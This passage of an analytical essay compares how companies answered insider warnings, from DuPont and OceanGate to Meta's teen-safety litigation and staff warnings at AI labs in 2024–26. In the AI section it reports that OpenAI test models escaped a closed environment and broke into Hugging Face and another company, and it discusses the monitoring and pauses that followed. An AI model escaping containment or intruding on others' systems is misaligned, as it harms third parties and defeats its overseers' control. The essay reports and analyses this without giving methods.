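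Her lawyers showed the jury an internal Meta document whose writer argued that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. A former Meta vice president testified that he had quit because he was deeply concerned about safety (Clough, 2026, *Meta Doesn't Understand Its Own Algorithms, Ex-VP Testifies*). Béjar told the jury that Meta's leaders had known of "staggering" rates of harm to children (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial*).

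The companies pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and said Kaley's own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors had to decide only whether her compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her illness, not whether the apps were the sole cause. In March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, they found for her by ten to two, according to MLex. They awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest.

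MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. Ten jurors, shown the company's papers and one woman's medical history, thought the design had contributed, but their verdict is little evidence about teenagers in general.

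### New Mexico and the broken promises

New Mexico won a separate child-safety case against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict. A jury found that the company had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for young people, where they faced predators. It ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million for a teen mental health fund and ordered Meta to change how its apps work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

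The insiders' warnings mattered most directly in a third New Mexico ruling, which concerned Facebook's promises to users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), the order identifies 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many by Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg, formerly his second-in-command. The judge found that Facebook went on making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them.

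A warning that management ignored was legally useful because it showed that the company knew its statements were wrong when it made them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside firm misused Facebook users' data, the company promised to tell people when apps misused their data. It notified users about two apps out of thousands.

The penalty is so large because the jury found almost 44 million violations of the state's consumer law, which allows up to $5,000 for each, or about $219.5 billion in total. The judge cut this to roughly $570 per violation. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion and argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or come to harm. This is a serious objection to the amount, and an appeal court may accept it. But it also shows why a deception claim suits insider evidence so well, since the state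 didn't have to prove that a feature made anyone ill, the point on which the science is weakest.

### What the 2026 settlement requires

The 2023 lawsuit reached trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case. Meta gave the court the highest estimate of what it might have to pay, $1.4 trillion, which the states never adopted. The trial was supposed to last about six weeks but ended in nine days with a settlement that covers most of the country. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

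*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, sets out the settlement's terms. Some terms become stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar ones.

| Term for users under 18 | From Meta alone | If competitors agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit that only a parent can lift | Two hours | One hour |
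| Night block that only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Meta must also hide like counts, mute notifications during school hours, remove cosmetic-surgery filters, respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. The time limits and the night block do not apply to direct messages. Most terms must stay in place for ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

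The settlement applies Béjar's point about defaults to the time limit, the night block and the like counts, but not to autoplay or the personalised feed that Meta's algorithm builds. Those stay on unless a teenager or a parent turns them off, and if Take a Break is any guide, very few teenagers will. Infinite scroll, the third feature that Béjar called inherently unsafe, is absent from the agreement, as a Stanford researcher pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Béjar told them that the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the significant problems.

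About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed, spread over ten years. That is roughly 0.6% of Meta's annual revenue of around $200 billion each year. The changes to the apps could cost more if teenagers spend less time on them, which is probably why Meta cared so much about its rivals. Almost a third of the total depends on competitors taking on similar restrictions and payments. Meta says that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. DuPont had a similar worry in the 1980s, when it preferred a worldwide limit on CFCs to an American one. But no treaty binds Meta's competitors, and Meta can only urge TikTok and YouTube to join in.

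An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If the new defaults work as badly as Take a Break did, the states should find out, but parents might again have to wait for a leak or a trial to learn about it.

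Others had the opposite objection to the terms. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a concern that the states had won concessions that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a law had imposed them. No court has tested this, because Meta agreed to the terms voluntarily, but legislators may not be able to extend the same rules to companies that refuse to sign.

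On the four-step scale, Meta's acknowledgement was mixed. It told the court that it had been alert to the risks to teenagers and had tried to address them, but it denied putting profit first or misleading anyone. It had written policies and optional tools by 2021. Its conduct changed noticeably in late 2024, when it made protective settings the default. A binding rule followed in August 2026, when a judge approved the settlement. The rule covers Meta and the states that signed, but not the rest of the industry.

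### School districts and the run of settlements

More than 1,200 school districts have also sued social media companies to recover what they spent on pupils' mental health. The first test case came from Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky. All four defendants settled in May 2026, weeks before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). Legal Examiner puts the total at $27 million, with $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and just over $2 million from Google.

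The companies also settled later test cases. In July a plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and then dropped her case against Meta. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. Two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, were due to have their cases heard together in Los Angeles in early November, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled with them on confidential terms.

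Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, asked lawyers about the settlements. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the companies have decent defences, since a plaintiff struggles to show that a particular feature harmed her, but are settling even cases they might win to avoid the risk of a massive verdict. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University points out that this defeats the purpose of test cases, which are supposed to serve as a sample, because litigants keep leaving the sample.

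Any valuation of the lawsuits is rough because it rests on one jury verdict. The Los Angeles proceeding includes more than 3,000 cases, and a second group in the federal courts is about as large. If every Los Angeles case were worth what Kaley won, the total would be $18 billion. Many of those plaintiffs presumably have weaker cases than hers, and her award is under appeal. A company can also settle without setting a precedent, admitting wrongdoing or changing its product. The states' agreement with Meta is unusual in requiring changes to the apps.

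### Documents or witnesses

The companies' own documents seem to have put them at more legal risk in these cases than the witnesses did. The documents were written at the time, by people with no lawsuit in mind. To show that Meta had withheld a number, Colorado's lawyer put the document in front of Mosseri, who twice answered "Correct", instead of relying on a whistleblower's memory. The $25 billion order in New Mexico contrasts Meta's public statements with what employees had told the company privately.

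The attorneys general used the same argument when they announced the settlement. Brian Schwalb, attorney general for the District of Columbia, accused Meta of calling its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed" the opposite, according to News From The States. Sarah Gardner, who runs a campaign group critical of Snap, thinks that company settled in November because a trial would have made thousands of its documents public. She is guessing at Snap's motives, but her guess fits the timing, and trials in which executives have to explain their old emails harm companies in ways other than damages.

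Witnesses could explain company decisions that the papers couldn't. A survey finding doesn't show why the company left a safety feature switched off, but Béjar could explain it because he had been in the teams that proposed such features. *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says* (Swift, 2026) calls him a "star witness" in three trials. Meta tried to keep him off the stand in Oakland, which suggests that its lawyers took him seriously. He was also easier to challenge than a document, because he had left the company in 2021 and campaigned against it since, and because his central claim, that Zuckerberg's culture made safety work practically impossible, is a judgement. The Next Web observes that his testimony counted for more in court than in the Senate because Meta's lawyers could cross-examine him.

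It is harder to say what would have happened without whistleblowers. TikTok and Snap have had no insider as well known as Haugen or Béjar, yet both settled before Kaley's trial began, and in Breathitt County both paid nearly as much as Meta did. That suggests lawyers could get internal papers from any of these companies by suing, once they found a way past Section 230. But lawsuits are slow, and somebody first has to suspect that the files contain evidence. Haugen gave the public reason to suspect Meta in 2021, two years before the states filed their case.

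## AI labs: staff warnings from 2024 to 2026

AI staff have seldom had to persuade their employers that a risk exists. When more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, warned in July 2026 that AI might advance beyond anyone's control, Anthropic's chief executive signed the warning. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had said it was "just not true" that Meta put profit ahead of safety. AI staff have had far more trouble getting the labs to slow down, and most of the changes the labs did make had a more direct cause than staff warnings.

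### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted OpenAI would handle powerful AI responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

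Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Within about a week, the company had dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. This is the clearest case at an AI lab of insiders causing a change in practice. No regulator had demanded it, and OpenAI had shown no sign of revising the agreements before reporters asked about them. The concession did not slow any product or reduce revenue. It concerned people's freedom to give warnings, not the dangers they might warn about.

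The company made no concessions on the larger complaint. That month it dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, which had been studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers*, the signatories were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current Google DeepMind employee. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

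The signatories argued that governments did not yet oversee the labs effectively, so staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. Existing whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They made four requests of AI companies:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
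- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI had met much of the first request two weeks earlier, so the letter cannot have caused that change, though it may have made it harder to reverse. The company replied to the second request by saying that it already had an anonymous hotline, but the company runs that hotline, so it fell short of what the signatories wanted. There is little sign that any lab accepted the fourth request, which would have meant giving up control over its secrets.

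### Resignations and weaker promises

Over the next two years the labs loosened some of their written safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk to test for before releasing a model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

In February 2026 several senior people left the labs within a few days of one another. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation letter describing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and warning of several connected crises, of which AI was one. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times that she had resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives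 to override its own rules". OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not affect the chatbot's answers.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which describes both departures, also reports that OpenAI had disbanded a seven-person team created in 2024 to keep its work in line with its founding mission. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. It is not publicly known whether her objections contributed to her dismissal.

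Neither resignation visibly changed practice. Sharma had not asked for any change. Hitzig's objection was specific, but OpenAI would have had to give up a source of income to satisfy her, and it was already introducing the advertisements.

In February, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by weakening its earlier commitment to pause development if its models turned out to have certain dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Staff at other labs could no longer point to a rival that had promised to stop on its own.

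### The Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff did not raise the alarm. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the police before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

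A week later, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement only a few sentences long. They wrote that the labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

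The wording commits nobody to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one later, with a neutral party checking that every company complied. Some outside experts compare this arrangement to nuclear arms control.

The signatories also disagreed about what to do with such tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collected their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally agreed slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might become urgent. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping but signed because governments could do something here that the labs could not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2024 letter, thought it was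 obviously good to have the option.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. On the first day, 1,134 people signed, and *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 267 of them did so anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. By the evening of 28 July, Anthropic's 546 signatories made up about 10% of its staff, OpenAI's 350 about 3%, and Google DeepMind's 199 about 2%.

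These shares are small, but the employee counts presumably include sales, legal and office staff. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was notably absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Staff at DuPont and OceanGate warned managers who had the power to act, whereas many of the people with the power to slow an AI lab signed this statement themselves and passed the request to a government.

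They had reasons to do so. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on optimism about AI, according to Axios, and the labs feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival or to China. The idea also predated the breach. On 4 June, Anthropic had disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The breach certainly brought the statement more attention, and probably more signatures.

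The US government did not build what the signatories had requested. President Trump called the supposed threat to humanity a "hoax". In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still proposing industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). He suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a metric every lab could use.

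### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI changed its own conduct within weeks of the statement. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. "Critical" is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, a rulebook that dates mostly from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

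On 18 August OpenAI went further. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its strongest models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, and computing is the company's main expense. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, Pachocki said, it had underestimated what the model could do.

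Fortune's reporter thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to the July statement (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The evidence points more strongly to the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the new safeguards, the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings. A company may not want to admit that its staff pushed it into something, but the dates support OpenAI's account. By 29 July, the day after the statement came out, Altman had already said that the breach had forced a pause in training. The signatories also had not asked any lab to pause.

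Staff may also have had influence in a less public way. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam, who had led the disbanded mission team. Axios does not give their reasons, so Freedman's view is an informed guess. If he is right, the threat of leaving gave staff's objections more weight, as Hirschman's account would predict. The people who got a "critical" threshold into the 2023 framework may also deserve some credit, since that rule obliged the company to act on Astra.

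OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, though at first only trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). By then, OpenAI had been training a significantly more powerful model for six days. The monitoring was the most likely of the August measures to last.

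Other labs also delayed or restricted models in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with staff letters. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April because of the risk it posed to other people's software. The head of the company's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, explained the danger publicly. This is a good example of insiders influencing a release, but they did so as part of their job and with their employer's agreement. In June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

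Anthropic had more staff signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" than any other company. In August, it announced that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The report also mentions "Model 2", a stronger model that employees used heavily and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell, so the lack of plans to release Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint.

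### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Early in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a series of social media posts. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had understood them but convinced themselves that they must win the race because nobody else would behave as responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

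His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

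Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic punished either man, and few employers tolerate such posts from their own team leaders. OceanGate, by contrast, sued David Lochridge after he took his concerns to a regulator. But an employer can tolerate a critic without acting on the warning, and neither company is known to have changed its plans because of Coxon.

Within days of Coxon's post, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 September in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Coxon's resignation probably did not prompt the proposal, since a company would struggle to draft one like it in two days and Pachocki had backed binding rules just before Coxon posted. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of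 6 September, Pachocki argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The resignation and the proposal probably both grew out of the summer's incidents. Coxon did reach one legislator, Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch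 with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies have about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, and some of the sources may not work at either. Their agreement shows that the debate was real, but not how many of their colleagues shared their view.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. The spokesperson also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good argument against the internal-only option, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. It supports the employees who wanted to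 stop training rather than the company's decision to carry on.

Both replies describe steps the companies took before the report appeared, so the report did not cause those steps. The employees' private objections may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the companies' internal documents.

Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to AI labs. In October Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The signatories of 2024 had asked for a way to reach independent experts, and evaluators working inside a lab nearly provide that. The labs had other reasons to invite them, including the summer's breaches, so staff letters explain the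 change at most in part.

On the four-step scale, the labs had acknowledged the risk before most of these warnings. Their written policies weakened in 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August. Some conduct changed, most clearly OpenAI's monitoring. No binding rule yet gave anyone the power to control the pace of the whole industry.

### Vague requests and commercial motives

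Some critics think the warnings are too vague to act on. Tech Brew complained about employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" online and then disappear. That criticism applies to Sharma's letter, but not to the four requests of 2024 or Hitzig's objection to advertising.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized "Pacing the Frontier" more sharply, calling it "softpedaling". If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it at once. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security lapses, whereas many signatories meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign the same request. But the ambiguity also meant that no one could say when a government had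 done enough to satisfy the 2026 signatories. The Berg letter of 1974 was easier to check because it named two types of experiment, and any biologist could tell whether a colleague was doing one.

Others suspect the warnings are a sales pitch, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The labs may gain from regulation too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned officials about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with their own. Critics of that campaign include David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Both companies were also preparing to go public while their leaders issued these warnings.

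Commercial motives explain the companies' statements better than their employees'. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and he had given up his job to write them. The Information reported that some investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings, so those investors evidently didn't think they helped sales. Publicity also doesn't explain why OpenAI would use a fifth more computing power for monitoring. A sincere warning can still serve its author's interests, as DuPont's support for a worldwide limit on CFCs did.

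OpenAI slowed down alone in August, which raises a hard question for the signatories about whether a lab really cannot do so. It accepted the burden of monitoring, held back its largest training run, and still released a model that its president thought people might one day regard as the beginning of artificial general intelligence (Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026)). A lab can evidently give up a few weeks and some computing power without waiting for a treaty. The August pause is much weaker evidence about how much a lab would lose by halting for a year, since competitors would have far longer to take advantage.

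## What separated the warnings that changed practice

In May 2024 OpenAI dropped its threat against departing employees within about a week of a news report. It also broke up a safety team that month, and the team's co-leader complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. DuPont's managers acted on their scientists' advice about CFCs but delayed acting on their doctor's advice about PFOA. Bob Bemer and Peter de Jager both wrote articles describing the same fault with two-digit years, but almost nobody acted on Bemer's, while companies did act after de Jager's.

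Pairs like these are the best evidence in the eight cases. Because the company or the danger is the same in both warnings, fewer things could explain the different responses than in a comparison between a biology laboratory and a submersible company.

| Case and insiders | What they asked for | Who could act | Cost of acting | Outside pressure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: 11 scientists (1974) | Put off two types of experiment | Each laboratory | Months of delay | Slight | Laboratories complied at once; NIH rules in 1976 |
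| Mirror bacteria: 38 scientists (2024) | Never create them | A few laboratories and funders | An exciting goal, some grants | Almost none | Known work had stopped by 2025; no binding rule |
| CFCs: two DuPont scientists (1986, 1988) | A cap, then a phase-out | Senior managers | A low-profit business, with dearer substitutes to sell | Lawsuit, likely US rules, then a treaty | New policy within months in 1986 and days in 1988; US production deadline of 1995 |
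| PFOA: DuPont's medical director (1982) | "Practical steps" to cut exposure | Managers of the Teflon business | About $1 million, plus $1 million a year | None until lawsuits around 2000 | DuPont stopped using it in 2013 |
| Year 2000 bug: Bemer (1971, 1979), de Jager (1993) | Four-digit years, then repairs | Owner of each program | Hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide | Auditors, regulators, customers | Little after Bemer; most repairs in 1996–99 |
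| Titan: an OceanGate director, then industry specialists (2018) | Hull tests, outside review | Stockton Rush | Time, money, perhaps the hull | Very little | A new hull after a crack, but no outside review; implosion in 2023 |
| Social media: Haugen and Béjar (2021) | Safer design and default settings | Mark Zuckerberg | Users' time, and so advertising | State and private lawsuits | Teenagers' defaults in 2024; binding terms in 2026 |
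| AI labs: current and former staff (2024–26) | Freedom to warn; tools for slowing the industry | Company heads and governments | Little for the first, a lead over rivals for the second | Press; few rules | Exit agreements changed in a week; no means of slowing the industry |

### Who would be hurt and what a change would cost

People might take a warning more seriously if they expected to be among the victims. This fits the biologists of 1974, since laboratory workers would have been the first to catch anything. It partly fits DuPont, which moved women out of the Teflon area within twelve days in 1981 but left its neighbours drinking PFOA for decades. But Rush dived in Titan himself, and the risk to his own life made no difference because he didn't believe in it. He died on one of the dives. DuPont's managers also had no more to fear from a thinner ozone layer than anyone else, yet they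 gave up CFCs.

CFCs are the best test of whether a substitute matters, because the same chemicals had several uses. Hairspray makers, who had a cheaper propellant, gave up CFCs years before refrigerator makers, whose substitutes cost more. A substitute seems to help only if it is cheap for whoever decides. An incinerator would have reduced the exposure of DuPont's neighbours, but it was not cheap for the Teflon powder business, and having that fix available did not protect them. A cheap fix is not always necessary, though, since firms began repairing computer dates before they had one.

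### The request and the evidence

A narrow request probably helps most when many people have to agree and then monitor one another. It does little to move a single person who rejects the premise. The Berg letter's short list of experiments was easy to check, and OpenAI could meet its former staff's complaint by dropping a contract term. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that nobody had yet designed, and the US government has not built them. But David Lochridge asked only for non-destructive testing of one hull, and OceanGate dismissed him. DuPont's scientists asked for far more in 1988 than in 1986, and their managers agreed sooner.

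Evidence that others could check helped de Jager a great deal, because any company could test its computers by setting their clocks forward. Béjar's surveys of teenagers were much easier to dispute. But warnings did not always need such evidence. The biologists of 1974 had no observed harm to point to, and nobody can examine a mirror bacterium. Good evidence can also take time to persuade people. DuPont kept its position for months after scientists linked CFCs to the ozone hole.

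### Competitors and outside pressure

DuPont wanted a worldwide limit on CFCs because American restrictions on aerosols had helped its foreign rivals. Meta accepted stricter terms on condition that its rivals did too. In these cases, a rule that bound competitors made a costly change easier to accept. The 1974 halt was voluntary and still held for about seven months. OpenAI slowed down alone in August 2026, though only for a few weeks. A company that skipped its year 2000 repairs mostly endangered itself, so competition gave it little reason to skip them. A rule that binds competitors seems to matter most when a sacrifice is large, lasts for years and gives rivals an advantage.

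Of the eight conditions, outside pressure best matches which warnings changed practice. In 1986 DuPont expected American rules on CFCs because of a lawsuit against the EPA. In 1984 almost no one outside the company knew about PFOA in the water, and DuPont changed only after others found out. Meta introduced protective defaults a year after the states sued, and banks fixed the dates in their systems while examiners monitored them. The biologists in both fields are the counterexamples, since they stopped with hardly any pressure. Pressure can also fail because a warning doesn't reach the right official, as when OSHA's email about Titan never reached the Coast Guard officer.

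A warning can help create the pressure, as DuPont's papers on PFOA and Haugen's documents did, so it is hard to separate the effects of the warning from those of the pressure.

### Who gave the warning, and when

The number of people behind a warning mattered surprisingly little, and their standing mattered more. More than 1,200 AI employees signed the 2026 statement, along with some of their bosses, while two scientists were enough to change DuPont's mind in 1988. The signatories of the Berg letter included the inventors of gene splicing. They could also carry out most of their request themselves, whereas the AI employees had to ask a government.

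The case of Tony Nissen, OceanGate's director of engineering, suggests that it can help an insider to have the power to withhold something the decision-maker needs. Rush dismissed Lochridge's concerns but wanted Nissen's approval, so Nissen forced more tests by refusing to give it.

De Jager's two attempts suggest that a nearer deadline can make the same facts persuasive. The Ozone Trends Panel's report had a similar effect on DuPont in March 1988. Neither field of biology had a deadline or an accident. A visible event gets people's attention, but they may still respond badly, as OceanGate did when it replaced a cracked hull without an outside review.

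### Which conditions can replace others

None of the eight conditions held in every success, so none looks necessary by itself. When a change demanded little of the people in charge, as with the 1974 halt, mirror bacteria and the exit agreements, persuasion or embarrassment was enough. More demanding changes, such as those involving refrigerants, PFOA and teenagers' time on Instagram, came only after someone outside the company created serious consequences for inaction. Year 2000 repairs also demanded a lot, but the approaching date provided part of the pressure. OceanGate faced a demanding request and almost no pressure to comply.

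Low cost can make up for a lack of outside pressure, and vice versa, but a warning probably needs at least one of them to change practice. OpenAI's new monitoring fits this rule least well, because it was expensive and no regulator had ordered it. Perhaps the Hugging Face breach and the company's own 2023 framework supplied the pressure instead.

The rule nearly amounts to the claim that people act when they would lose more by not acting. It is still useful because an observer can find out much of what matters before the outcome is known, including who would pay, which regulator has jurisdiction and whether anyone outside knows enough to sue.

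Evidence and reputation also seem able to substitute for each other. De Jager didn't need a great reputation because anyone could run the test, while the Berg letter's signatories had reputations but no evidence of harm. The remaining conditions helped but weren't essential. For example, a rule that binds competitors matters less when the request is short and narrow, because nobody falls far behind in a few months.

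### What eight cases can support

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of those combinations, so many other rules would fit the cases just as well. Knowing how each case ended also affects the judgement of which conditions were present. The PFOA incinerator can be counted as an available substitute or an unaffordable one, depending on whose budget is considered.

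These cases are better for disproving simple rules, such as the idea that people who share a danger are always cautious, than for establishing general ones. Two of them come from the same company, and the AI lab and mirror bacteria cases are still unfolding.

### Earlier comparisons

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and overfishing. Experts on each hazard identified when the warnings came, traced how people used them, and described the costs, benefits and lessons. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that decades often passed between identifying a problem and acting on it effectively, and in some cases more than a century. Its advice includes long-term monitoring, comparing alternatives, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" instead of waiting for proof. According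 to the 2001 preface, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, which agrees with the experience of DuPont's doctors.

But the editors chose only hazards for which preventive action came too late or not at all. Successes might share whatever these 14 failures have in common, so the histories can't show what would have worked. The lessons are mostly for governments and offer little help in predicting which warning a company will accept.

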